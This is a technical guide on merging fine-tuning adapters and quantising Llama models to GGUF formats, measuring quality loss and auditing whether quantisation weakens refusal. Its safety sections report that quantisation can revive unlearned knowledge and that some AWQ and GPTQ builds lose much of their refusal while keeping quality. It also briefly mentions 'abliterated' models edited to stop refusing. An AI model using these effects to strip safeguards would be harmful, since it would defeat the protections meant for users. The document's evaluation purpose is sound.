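Axolotl, an open-source training program, now offers a similar method for NVFP4. A version for Q4_K_M would have to reproduce llama.cpp's choice of scales, its mix of tensor types and the effect of any importance matrix at every training step. That would be a research project for the router company, which could reduce rounding with much less work by using a slightly larger file format.

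### Merging into a base that is already in 4 bits

The on-grid case does much more damage at 4 bits. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models stored in NVFP4 and MXFP4. The paper's "naive merge" expands the 4-bit weights, adds the adapter's product and rounds the sum back to 4 bits. The tasks were to classify bank customers' questions (Banking77) and general requests (CLINC150) by intent, and news articles (AG News) by topic. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

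| Model and format | Task | Base | With adapter, before merging | After naive merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NVFP4 | Banking77 | 49.2 | 93.0 | 55.6 |
| | CLINC150 | 60.1 | 97.7 | 68.4 |
| | AG News | 76.3 | 93.7 | 80.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, MXFP4 | Banking77 | 73.9 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| | CLINC150 | 67.5 | 96.9 | 94.3 |
| | AG News | 74.0 | 92.5 | 89.9 |

On Banking77 the merged Llama model kept only about 15% of what fine-tuning had gained. As in the arithmetic above, a quantiser picks the 4-bit weights closest to the ones it is given, and if the base is already on the grid and the update is small, those are the base weights. Searching better for the closest weights makes this worse or no better. AWQ and a search for the scales with the least squared error gave almost the same accuracy as plain rounding. GPTQ did far better, at 91.5%, because it corrects for earlier errors and so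 doesn't simply return the base.

The gpt-oss losses were small because adding the update changed the MXFP4 scale, which must be a power of two, in 30% of the blocks. When Li, Wang and colleagues merged only those blocks, the model performed as well as after the full merge, whereas merging only the other 70% left it performing like the base. The resulting change to the weights was much larger than the update and pointed mostly in other directions, but this did little harm to performance. This supports the idea that an update can remain effective despite a lot of noise, at least for classification.

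The paper's own method, Scale-QLoRA, leaves the 4-bit codes alone and trains only the block scales, which it rounds during training. Merging therefore changes nothing, and the merged Llama model scored 93.7% on Banking77. Rounding all the weights during training did about as well, at 93.0%, but each training step took 3.9 times as long. That approach also ties the adapter to one quantiser. Switching to ordinary variants of nearest rounding lowered accuracy by about a point, and more unusual rounding rules reduced it to almost zero. llama.cpp has changed how it picks Q4_K scales at least once, so an adapter trained with one version's rounding might not suit the next version.

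Neither this study nor the one from Abacus.AI tested GGUF k-quants. The BF16 result applies directly to a merge saved in BF16 before conversion to GGUF. The collapse on Banking77 applies to a base that is already in 4 bits, which a router company starting from Meta's 16-bit weights doesn't have. Li, Wang and colleagues write that the usual route of fine-tuning and merging in 16 bits, then quantising, suffers the same loss. They didn't measure this, and their explanation requires a base whose weights are already on the quantisation grid.

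It is still easy to repeat the mistake with llama.cpp. Its `llama-export-lora` tool adds an adapter to a GGUF base and writes a new model, by default to a file whose name ends in `f16`, according to Debian's *export-lora*, a copy of the tool's instructions. Someone who has only a Q4_K_M base could merge the adapter into that and quantise the result to Q4_K_M again. The merged model looks like a normal 16-bit model, but its base weights were already rounded to 4-bit levels before the merge. Giving the tool a 16-bit or 32-bit base would be safer.

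### Adapters trained with QLoRA

QLoRA keeps the base in NF4 to save memory. Call this version N(W) and its rounding error e, so that N(W) = W + e. During training the model computes with

W + e + sBA

If the company then merges the adapter into Meta's 16-bit weights, it gets W + sBA. This removes the error e, but the adapter may have learnt to compensate for part of it. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report written with an AI model, describes QLoRA as LoRA with a different starting point. It shows that the adapter can cancel the whole error only if the error's rank is no higher than the adapter's, which is almost never the case.

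The company could instead expand the NF4 weights to 32 bits and merge the adapter into those. This reproduces the trained model exactly, but the conversion to Q4_K_M then adds a second rounding error. If the two errors are independent and about equal in size, the finished build is √2 times as far from W + sBA as it would be with a merge into the original weights. However, merging into the original weights leaves the build √2 times as far from the model the company trained as merging into the expanded weights does. Neither is obviously better, so it makes sense to compare both merged models before quantising.

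Calling `merge_and_unload()` while the base is still loaded in 4 bits is a riskier shortcut. Li, Yang and colleagues note that PEFT then expands the weights, adds the adapter and rounds them to 4 bits again. This is the same naive merge that did so badly on Banking77, except that it uses NF4 and the Banking77 merge used NVFP4.

LoftQ is one of two other methods that try to close the gap. It chooses the 4-bit base and the adapter's starting values together, so that their sum is close to W before training begins. In a simulation reported by Li, Yang and colleagues, using the settings of the official LoftQ models, this reduced the error to 67% of the plain NF4 error. Hugging Face's software then multiplied the adapter by a quarter, which raised the error to 96%.

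QA-LoRA restricts the adapter so that it adds the same amount to every weight in a quantisation group. The adapter can then be merged by changing the group's offset without changing the codes, and *QA-LoRA* (2023) proves that this merge is exact. It would not be exact in Q4_K, which stores each sub-block's minimum as a 6-bit whole number. In the earlier example sub-block, the minimum can change only in steps of 0.0025, about six times the update of 0.0004.

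### Keeping the adapter separate

llama.cpp can also load the adapter from its own file and add its effect while the model runs:

```bash
python3 convert_lora_to_gguf.py ./router-adapter/ --base ./Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct/ --outfile router-lora.gguf
./llama-server -m Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Q4_K_M.gguf --lora router-lora.gguf
```

When the adapter is left unmerged, the program computes each adapted matrix's output from the base's 4-bit weights and adds the output of the adapter's two small matrices. The base still has its rounding error, but the update is not rounded to 4 bits. The conversion script stores adapter weights in 32 bits by default, according to Hugging Face's copy of it, *convert lora to gguf*, so a rank-16 adapter for all seven matrices in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 42 million weights, takes 168 MB. Several adapters can share one copy of the base.

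Keeping the adapter separate slows the model because it requires extra multiplications. In a single run that didn't use llama.cpp, Li, Wang and colleagues found that a separate adapter made prompt processing 5.6% slower and generation 24% slower.

The adapter can also fail to take full effect. Sandha and colleagues used vLLM, a program for serving models, which rounded the base model's output to BF16 before adding the adapter's contribution. In a small test model, this reduced the adapter to 40–50% of its proper strength. In another case, vLLM skipped 80 of an adapter's 232 matrices without reporting an error. The rounding problem is less likely in llama.cpp, which keeps the results of its matrix multiplications in 32 bits. The company can check for skipped matrices by looking at how many adapter tensors llama.cpp reports at start-up. The company's adapter should have 448, two for each of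 224 matrices.

A simpler mistake is to start the server without the `--lora` option, which runs the base model alone. People can also pair an adapter with the wrong base. Hugging Face's *LLaMa Mesh QLoRa 64 F16 GGUF*, a download page for an adapter, gives a command with `base_model.gguf` as a placeholder, so each user has to choose the base and its quantisation. A QLoRA adapter is mismatched here too, because the rounding errors in a Q4_K_M base differ from those in the NF4 base used for training.

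### Unlearning that 4-bit rounding reversed

The best evidence that 4-bit rounding can undo a change to an ordinary high-precision model comes from research on unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, trained models to forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books and then quantised them. Models trained with methods also designed to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

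One of these methods trained the model against the books while keeping its other predictions close to their old values. The model's score for reproducing passages fell from 99.8 to 13.0. It was 12.4 after 8-bit rounding but 75.6 after 4-bit rounding, not far below the original model's 85.3 at 4 bits. The score for related knowledge that the model was supposed to keep also returned almost exactly to the original's 4-bit level. This looks more like a return to the old model than random damage. GPTQ and AWQ didn't prevent this recovery when the team tested them on the news articles.

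Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to small weight updates. Unlearning methods use very low learning rates to protect the rest of the model, so nearly all weights round to the same 4-bit values as they did before unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a similar account and puts the threshold for changing a 4-bit value at half a rounding step. That threshold is exact only for weights that start in the middle of a rounding interval, because weights near an edge can cross it with a much smaller update. If weights are evenly spread within their intervals, the arithmetic suggests that the average update should survive rounding. The unlearned knowledge still came back, which is a good reason not to rely on that average.

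*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) offers a different explanation, in which forgetting depends on a few very sensitive directions in the weights and rounding noise easily disrupts them. Larger updates should help if the problem is that the updates are too small, but if forgetting is too sensitive to noise, training should aim for a solution that tolerates small errors.

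Both have had some success. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. With the method described above, the score for reproducing passages then stayed at about 16 at both precisions. But the results depended heavily on the settings, and with another method the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2. *QUAIL* adds a training penalty that pushes the model's outputs further from the old ones, and reports much less recovery at 4 bits.

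Other methods seem less affected. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding raised one measure of remembered news facts by 9.4 points, to 28.8, and lowered the same measure for the books by 5.4 points. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, including on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, although 4-bit rounding reduced the model's general usefulness. Rounding therefore doesn't always reverse unlearning, but when it does, a test at full precision can miss the reversal.

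The problem may extend to ordinary fine-tuning. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DAQ* that standard quantisers can damage the small weight changes made after a model's main training, because they measure error against the final weights and ignore the base model's weights. In an FP8 pilot, they recovered a model's trained style by rounding the weights so as to preserve the direction of those changes. Style is much of what the router company wants from its fine-tune.

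A small safety update could disappear in the same way. Suppose the company finds that its fine-tuned model refuses less often and adds a short, gentle round of training on refusals. The 16-bit model might pass its safety test while the Q4_K_M build fails it, even though the larger change in style survives. This is an inference from the unlearning results, which didn't involve refusals or GGUF files. It applies only to the added update, because the refusals Meta trained into the model are part of the base weights and losing that update wouldn't remove them.

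### A recommended order of work

For the router company, this order keeps the update intact for as long as possible and shows where any loss occurs:

1. Train the adapter on the 16-bit base if there is enough memory. If only QLoRA fits, record the NF4 settings, since they are needed to rebuild the training base.
2. Test the adapter before merging, on the same base it had in training. These answers are the reference for everything that follows.
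3. Load the original base in 32 bits, merge, and save in 32 bits. Use float16 if memory is short.
4. Run the same prompts through the merged model. If it has already drifted back towards the base, the merge is at fault and quantising can wait.
5. Convert with `--outtype f32`, or `f16` after a float16 merge. For most fine-tunes this probably makes little difference compared with BF16, but it costs only disk space and time.
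6. Quantise once, directly to Q4_K_M. The importance matrix can come from a 16-bit copy of the merged model, because the average inputs will be almost identical.
7. Test the 4-bit build with prompts for each change that the fine-tune was meant to make, including small ones such as a few added refusals.

If a change is present in step 4 but missing in step 7, the easiest remedy to try is a larger format. The unlearning results at 8 bits stayed close to those at full precision, so Q8_0 is a useful check even if the file is too big for everyday use. The company could also run the adapter separately over a Q4_K_M base. If neither works, it can train the missing behaviour more strongly and repeat the merge from the original weights, not the 4-bit build.

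## Measuring the loss of quality

The router company now has a Q4_K_M build and the 16-bit file it came from. Comparing them can take a few minutes with a standard text or several weeks with the company's own support questions. On ordinary English benchmarks, Q4_K_M loses so little quality that the tests barely detect it, at least in models with 8 billion weights or more. Still, a few per cent of answers change. There is much less evidence about very long inputs, other languages and fine-tuned models, and the company may have to deal with all three.

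### Perplexity

Perplexity is the check that needs the least compute, and llama.cpp's `llama-perplexity` tool calculates it. Because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, gains on some tokens can hide losses on others. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.4 twice in a row, while the quantised build gives it 0.8 and then 0.2. Both pairs multiply to 0.16, so the perplexity is 2.5 in each case, even though the two models' predictions are quite different.

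In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared quantised models with the originals token by token. The quantised models' log-probabilities looked like the originals' with symmetric noise added. Symmetric noise of any size leaves perplexity unchanged, but the model's text gets worse as the noise grows.

### KL divergence

KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, including those that didn't come next. If *p* is the original's distribution and *q* the quantised build's, then at one position in the text

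KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*i*) ln( *p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*) )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose a customer's message begins "The light on my router is blinking" and only three tokens are possible:

| Next token | Original, *p* | 4-bit build, *q* | *p* ln(*p*/*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.109 |
| orange | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
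| blue | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.069 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.040 |

The reported figure is the mean over all positions in a test text. Calculating it takes more work than calculating perplexity because it also requires running the original model and saving its probabilities.

KL divergence measures how far a model's predictions have moved, but not whether they have become better or worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared it with benchmark scores for 28 GGUF builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 quantised builds of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model from Mistral. Across all builds, those with higher divergence tended to score lower (rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among the builds closest to the original, the relationship disappeared (0.00 and −0.24). Perplexity and a dozen other variants predicted the scores no better.

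This result calls for some caution. The team set its cut-off for "close to the original" at a point where the correlation was no longer significant, which is circular. But when they took every build that kept 99% of the original's score, the correlations were still only −0.07 and −0.23. With about 20 builds in each group, they could have missed a weak relationship. Some of the team also work at ByteShape, which publishes its own GGUF builds. Still, their advice to reject builds with a high KL divergence, but not to choose between two good builds based on small differences in it, seems sound.

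*Total variation* is a related measure that is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, or 0.10 in the example. Its average over many decisions roughly equals the share of them that change, according to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026).

### Answers that flip

Counting changed answers directly requires running both models on the same set of questions. Dutta and colleagues defined a *flip* as an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They tested six quantisation schemes, none of them GGUF, on Llama 2 and Yi chat models. Across seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

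In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) later counted flips for Q4_K_M, including changes from one wrong answer to another, which Dutta and colleagues left out. They tested two "decision models" on 31,275 public questions. Cloudflare built these models on the Qwen3.5 architecture to pick one option from a fixed list, for example to classify the purpose of a customer's message.

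| Model and build | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, Q8_0 | 183 | 83 | 82 | 18 | 0.00 |
| 9B, Q4_K_M | 1,108 | 527 | 413 | 168 | −0.36 |
| 9B, NVFP4 | 1,426 | 769 | 472 | 185 | −0.95 |
| 27B, Q8_0 | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −0.07 |
| 27B, Q4_K_M | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −0.02 |
| 27B, NVFP4 | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −0.65 |

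The 27B model's Q4_K_M build changed 3.2% of its answers, but its accuracy fell by only 0.02 points ((436 − 430)/31,275), so accuracy alone doesn't show how much the answers changed. NVFP4 did clearly worse, even though the 27B model's NVFP4 build is larger than its Q4_K_M build. These NVFP4 builds round activations as well as weights to 4 bits, so their results are weak evidence about Q4_K_M.

The table's counts include a small effect from the software, because the 16-bit reference ran in a different program. Blagojevich and Sunderland also ran the 16-bit models in llama.cpp on a subset of 2,400 questions. With both versions in the same program, Q4_K_M changed 5.79% of the 9B model's answers and 3.50% of the 27B model's. Restarting llama.cpp changed none, so nearly all of the difference comes from the rounding.

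Almost as many answers improve as get worse, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain that models are less sure of their wrong answers, so those change more often. Llama 2 7B, quantised to 4 bits with GPTQ, changed 9.3% of its right answers and 15.3% of its wrong ones. On a question with four options, a changed wrong answer would have a one in three chance of becoming right if the three remaining options were equally likely, and in practice the chance is usually higher.

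### Which answers flip

An answer's *margin* is the model's lead for its first choice over its second. If rounding adds an error to that lead, the answer flips when the error is large enough to reverse it. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied this in reward models, which score other models' answers. It treats the error as normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so that for a margin *m*

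P(flip) = Φ(−|*m*|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of half of σ flips 31% of the time, a lead of σ 16% and a lead of 2σ about 2%. In 30 combinations of model and quantiser, at least 88.9% of the flips had a lead below 2σ. The formula failed badly in one further test, of Qwen2.5-3B as a judge of answers with plain 4-bit rounding. It predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, and 37.6% did, many of them from leads of 3σ to 5σ.

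Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) give a slightly different account, in which rounding systematically shrinks the margins. In their model the new margin is about *c* × *m* + *b*, with *c* usually below one. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that this fit predicts flip rates across 16 language models with a median error of 1.0 percentage point. Proportional shrinkage makes a lead easier for the remaining error to reverse, but can't reverse it alone.

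*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) applied the same fit to a small model that picks an answer in a single pass. At 4 bits, *c* was 1.01, so the margins hardly shrank in proportion to their size. They fell by a constant 0.43 on average, with a scatter of 1.30 around the line. The fit predicted that 4.2% of answers would flip, and 5.4% did. Scatter seems to have mattered more than shrinkage in this model, but either would be expected to flip uncertain answers first.

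Blagojevich and Sunderland's results for Q4_K_M support this. The 9B model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions, and 90% of the flips were on those questions. The 27B model gave its top answer a probability of at least 0.9 on 19,233 questions, and Q4_K_M changed four of those answers.

This is reassuring, but the uncertain cases can be important. CLINC150, a test of sorting customer requests, includes requests that fall outside the assistant's job. The 9B model's 4-bit builds changed 2.0 to 2.6% of their answers to those requests and only 0.2% of the rest. If the router company's assistant has to recognise questions it shouldn't handle, the company should test those separately.

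### Benchmark accuracy

Kurt ran the most complete published comparison of llama.cpp formats on the company's starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It covers 13 formats, all made with the same command and no importance matrix, and five benchmarks:

- GSM8K, school maths problems that take several steps
- HellaSwag, choosing the sensible continuation of a passage
- IFEval, following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit
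- MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects
- TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions

Scores are in per cent, and the perplexity comes from WikiText-2.

| Format | Size, MiB | GSM8K | HellaSwag | IFEval | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 15,317 | 77.63 | 72.51 | 78.93 | 63.50 | 54.79 | 69.47 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 8,138 | 77.48 | 72.52 | 78.79 | 63.43 | 54.81 | 69.41 | 7.33 |
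| Q5_K_M | 5,460 | 78.54 | 72.33 | 78.67 | 62.80 | 54.45 | 69.36 | 7.40 |
| Q4_K_M | 4,685 | 77.41 | 72.35 | 79.06 | 62.43 | 54.49 | 69.15 | 7.56 |
| Q4_K_S | 4,468 | 77.33 | 72.79 | 80.26 | 62.06 | 53.40 | 69.17 | 7.62 |
| Q4_0 | 4,438 | 75.66 | 71.88 | 77.46 | 62.20 | 52.68 | 67.98 | 7.74 |
| Q3_K_S | 3,487 | 68.31 | 71.87 | 73.89 | 59.31 | 54.08 | 65.49 | 8.96 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean anything. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the standard error of its score is

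√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ) = √( 0.776 × 0.224 / 1,319 ) ≈ 0.0115

or about 1.1 points. For the difference between two builds, treated as independent, it is about 1.6 points, so a difference has to exceed roughly 3.2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Q4_K_M is 0.22 points below F16 and Q4_0 is 1.97 below, both well within that range. Q3_K_S is 9.32 points below, which is a real loss.

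This calculation is conservative because all the builds answered the same problems. A question-by-question comparison would detect smaller differences, but Kurt doesn't publish one.

MMLU has many more questions, so its standard errors are about 0.4 points and the threshold for a difference is close to 1.1. Q4_K_M's loss of 1.07 points is borderline, and one such result among five benchmarks would be weak evidence. But Q4_K_S loses 1.44 points and Q4_0 loses 1.30, so 4-bit rounding probably does reduce this model's factual knowledge, by about a point on MMLU.

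The five-benchmark average has a standard error of about half a point, judging from Kurt's figures for the separate tests. Kurt nevertheless recommends Q4_K_S over Q4_K_M because it is smaller and scores higher. The difference in average score is only 0.02 points, which is no evidence of higher quality, and Q4_K_S has slightly worse perplexity. The choice between them therefore depends on whether saving 218 MiB of memory matters. Similarly, Q5_0's average of 69.92 (not shown in the table) is no evidence that 5-bit rounding improves a model. Kurt also warns against treating such small gains as proof that one version is better.

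Kurt's appendix shows one large difference between F16 and Q4_K_M that doesn't appear in the main results. The GSM8K scores above come from a lenient scorer that looks for the final number anywhere in the answer. Under a strict scorer, which also requires the expected wording, F16 scores 24.64% and Q4_K_M 14.48%, a difference of more than six standard errors. Q4_K_M gets the sums right as often as F16 but writes the result in the expected form less often. The strict score doesn't fall steadily with the number of bits, since Q3_K_S scores 22.14% and Q5_0 37.68%. If a company program reads the assistant's answers, their format needs checking as well as their content.

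Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to whether a build still refuses harmful requests, which needs tests of its own.

### Where four bits may cost more

Kurt tested one dense model on fairly short English questions. The claim that 4 bits cost almost nothing is weaker outside those conditions.

**Long reasoning.** A model that reasons at length has more chances to make a mistake. If rounding caused a fatal error at one token in 10,000 and the model never corrected it, a 300-token answer would contain such an error 3% of the time and a 30,000-token answer 95% of the time. Models do correct some of their mistakes, so the real effect should be smaller. *Precision on Demand* (2026) found that, in a small local model solving GSM8K problems, lower precision was more likely to change the next token at steps where the model was uncertain. A changed number or operator can alter the final answer.

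The best GGUF evidence on long answers comes from *Summary of Qwen3.5 GGUF Evaluations + My Evaluation Method* (Marie, 2026). Marie tested quantised versions of four Qwen3.5 models, with 9, 27, 35 and 397 billion weights, on 750 to 998 questions in coding, science, maths and general knowledge. The models could write up to 32,000 tokens per answer. For the three smaller models, Marie concludes that 4-bit builds are "very safe" overall, 3-bit builds are sometimes too poor and 2-bit builds are best avoided.

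Marie reports the relative increase in errors and doesn't consider changes of less than about 10% meaningful. By that measure, Kurt's Q4_K_M build made 1% more errors than F16 on GSM8K and 3% more on MMLU, while Q3_K_S made 42% more on GSM8K. Marie's samples were too small for separate results by benchmark, so a loss confined to long reasoning could have gone unnoticed. Publishers have also updated several of the files since then. Easy tests did not reveal the damage in these models, as scores on a set of easy to moderately difficult maths problems stayed roughly stable even at 2 bits.

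**Long inputs.** Blagojevich and Sunderland divided their questions by length. The share of answers that Q4_K_M changed was 1.15 percentage points higher in the longest quarter than in the shortest, and the difference for NVFP4 was about the same. The longer questions may also be harder. Their tasks consist mostly of short passages and contracts, so the result does not measure the effect on a prompt of 60,000 tokens, such as a full product manual. If the company plans to paste manuals into the prompt, it would need to test that itself, with the same setting for stored keys and values that it will use on the server.

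**Other languages.** All five of Kurt's benchmarks and all twelve tasks in the Cloudflare comparison are in English. A model has usually been trained on less text in, say, Polish than in English and is less confident in its Polish answers, so the work on margins suggests that more of them would flip. An importance matrix made from English encyclopaedia articles could add to the problem, because it ranks columns by how much they matter for English. This is an inference, but a company with Polish customers would be safer treating the English results as a best case.

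**Tool use.** An assistant that looks up warranties has to call the right function with the right serial number. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that quantised models using tools mostly made more of the mistakes they had already made at full precision. Only 0.18% of the failures were new. Gemma 4, for example, already tended to invent plausible tools that didn't exist, and quantisation strengthened that tendency. The 16-bit model's failures are therefore a good list of things for the company to check in the 4-bit build. Nikolić and colleagues found that when builds of Qwen3.6 had higher KL divergence, their tool calls differed from the original's more often. Among the builds closest to the original, though, tool-calling scores didn't fall reliably as divergence rose.

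**Small models.** Dutta and colleagues found that larger models usually flip less, although Llama 2 70B still flipped 3 to 8% of its answers at 4 bits. For Q4_K_M, the two Cloudflare models differ clearly on the 2,400-question subset but only slightly on the full set, at 3.5% and 3.2%, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Qwen2.5-3B flipped 37.6% of its decisions under plain 4-bit rounding, which is cruder than Q4_K_M, but that result is still a good reason to test a 3B model with particular care.

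When memory is limited, a larger model at 4 bits is often a better choice than a smaller one at 16 bits. Cloudflare's 27B model in Q4_K_M takes 16.6 GB and was about 1.45 points more accurate than the 9B model at 16 bits, which takes 18.2 GB.

The available GGUF results don't show that mixture-of-experts models lose more quality than other models, though one might expect this because rounding can change which experts a token goes to. Marie judged 4 bits safe for a set of models that includes the 35B Qwen3.5, which is a mixture-of-experts model, and one 2-bit build of the 397B version lost little quality. In Nikolić and colleagues' test, 18 of the 28 builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept at least 99% of the original's average score, though the builds ranged from about 2 to 6 bits per weight.

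### What is known about fine-tuned models

Hardly anyone has compared a fine-tuned model at Q4_K_M with its own 16-bit version. The closest evidence is from the Cloudflare models, which were adapted to a narrow job that includes sorting customer requests and lost 0.36 and 0.02 points. But they choose from a list and don't write replies, so the result doesn't cover tone, length or invented details.

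*The Vulnerability Window* tested fine-tuned reward models with NF4. Quantising GRM-Llama-3.2-3B changed 2.68% of its decisions and lowered its accuracy by 0.34 points, a drop that may be due to chance. These results resemble those for general models. None of these comparisons also quantised the base model, so they can't show whether fine-tuning makes a model more sensitive to rounding. They also don't rule out the possibility, raised by the work on merging, that rounding removes part of a very small adapter update.

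Fine-tuning could widen the margins on the trained task, which would make those answers less likely to change under quantisation. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, 4% of items from the model's own family of tasks had a margin below one, compared with 59% on public test sets, and the same rounding flipped more answers on the public sets. The router company might therefore find that quantisation changes few answers to routine questions but more answers to unusual ones.

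Modifying a model can reduce its quality more than quantising it does. Marie also tested the two most popular GGUF versions of Qwen3.5 9B that other people had "abliterated", or edited to stop them refusing requests. Even at 6 bits, both did significantly worse than the unedited model in Q4_K_L, a 4-bit format.

### A test plan for the support assistant

The company should compare its Q4_K_M build with its own merged 16-bit model, using questions that it kept out of both the training data and the calibration text.

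1. Measure perplexity and KL divergence on a file of held-out chats. Two commands do it:

```bash
# Save the 16-bit model's probabilities, then compare the build with them
./llama-perplexity -m router-bf16.gguf -f heldout.txt --kl-divergence-base router.kld
./llama-perplexity -m router-Q4_K_M.gguf --kl-divergence-base router.kld --kl-divergence
```

With Llama-3.1's vocabulary, the saved file takes up about 250 KB per scored token, or about 25 GB for 100,000 tokens. Running the second command on a Q8_0 build as well gives a baseline. If Q4_K_M's divergence is many times higher than Q8_0's, something may have gone wrong in the conversion.

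2. Collect about 500 real customer questions with answers that someone can mark as right or wrong, such as the correct reset procedure or the correct warranty lookup. Include enough long conversations, tool calls, out-of-scope requests and messages in each language that customers use to look at each group separately.

3. Run both models on all of them with the same chat template and a temperature of zero. Mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

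4. Count the answers that got worse and those that got better, and read every one that got worse. Check separately whether the company's software can still parse the output.

5. If the losses are unacceptable or fall mainly in one group, repeat the test with Q5_K_M, which adds about 775 MiB, and then with Q8_0.

Five hundred questions will not settle small differences. Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a formula for the smallest change in accuracy that such a comparison can reliably detect:

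δ ≈ 2.8 × √( *d*/*m* )

Here *m* is the number of questions and *d* is the share on which one model is right and the other wrong. The factor of 2.8 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If the models disagree on 6% of 500 questions, δ is about 3 points. Detecting a loss of 1 point would take around 4,700 questions, so most companies will learn more from reading the changed answers than from the overall score.

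## Whether 4-bit rounding changes what a model refuses

Recent audits disagree about whether an instruct model such as Meta's, quantised to 4 bits without further fine-tuning, still refuses what the original refuses. *Q-resafe* reports that every quantisation technique it compared weakened safety, and that post-training methods weakened it most. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and concluded that compression systematically degrades refusal. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) also tested six models, using the same 4-bit format (NF4), and found almost no change. Kaya cites *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) among audits that found little change at 4 bits, or more refusal in some models.

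Two of the audits included Q4_K_M, and neither found a clear overall change in refusal. Of the other 4-bit builds, some complied more often and some refused more often, and nobody has found a reliable way to predict which.

### An audit of 51 builds

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, by Sahil Kadadekar, tests the common assumption that a quantised model that still answers well also refuses as well as it did before. The audit covers six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights: two from Llama-3.2, two from Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and Microsoft's Phi-2. It compares 51 versions of these models (six baselines, 34 GGUF builds and 11 builds made with AWQ or GPTQ). Each model answered 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts.

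Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points while its quality improves or drops by no more than 2 points. A company that looked only at quality would approve such a build. Kadadekar measures quality with BERTScore, which compares an answer with a reference answer by meaning as well as wording.

| Format | Builds | Hidden dangers | Rejected | Largest change in judged refusal, points |
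|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.36 |

The last column gives the largest change in either direction, based on a language model's labels for the answers. "Rejected" means that a build failed the audit's overall check, which combined these labels with the direct safety tests.

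The Q4_K_M result is reassuring about large losses in refusal but is weaker evidence about small ones. Nearly all the published refusal changes are multiples of 1/220, so the rate seems to be based on 220 prompts, and a change of 2.73 points would be six of them. If two builds get different labels on 10% of those prompts, the smallest detectable change is about 6 points, by the formula in the test plan for quality. One of the six Q4_K_M builds also failed the overall check. It may have been Mistral-7B's, on which the judge and a program that searches for refusal phrases differed by 65 points, the widest gap in the audit.

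The AWQ and GPTQ results look much worse. Seven of the 11 builds were hidden dangers, with losses of 12 to 68 points on the audit's direct measure of refusal:

| Model | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −61.8 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −22.7 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | −15.9 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | not tested | −55.5 |

Both Qwen2.5-1.5B builds lost quality and refusal together, so a quality check would have caught them.

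### Whether the AWQ and GPTQ losses come from rounding

The AWQ and GPTQ builds probably differed from their baselines in the software that ran them as well as in their weights. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in llama.cpp through Ollama, the AWQ builds in AutoAWQ and the GPTQ builds in AutoGPTQ. Each model has one baseline, probably from the GGUF runs, which Kadadekar had completed earlier. For two models the baseline seems to have been the Q8_0 build, since the audit compares only four Q8_0 builds with a baseline.

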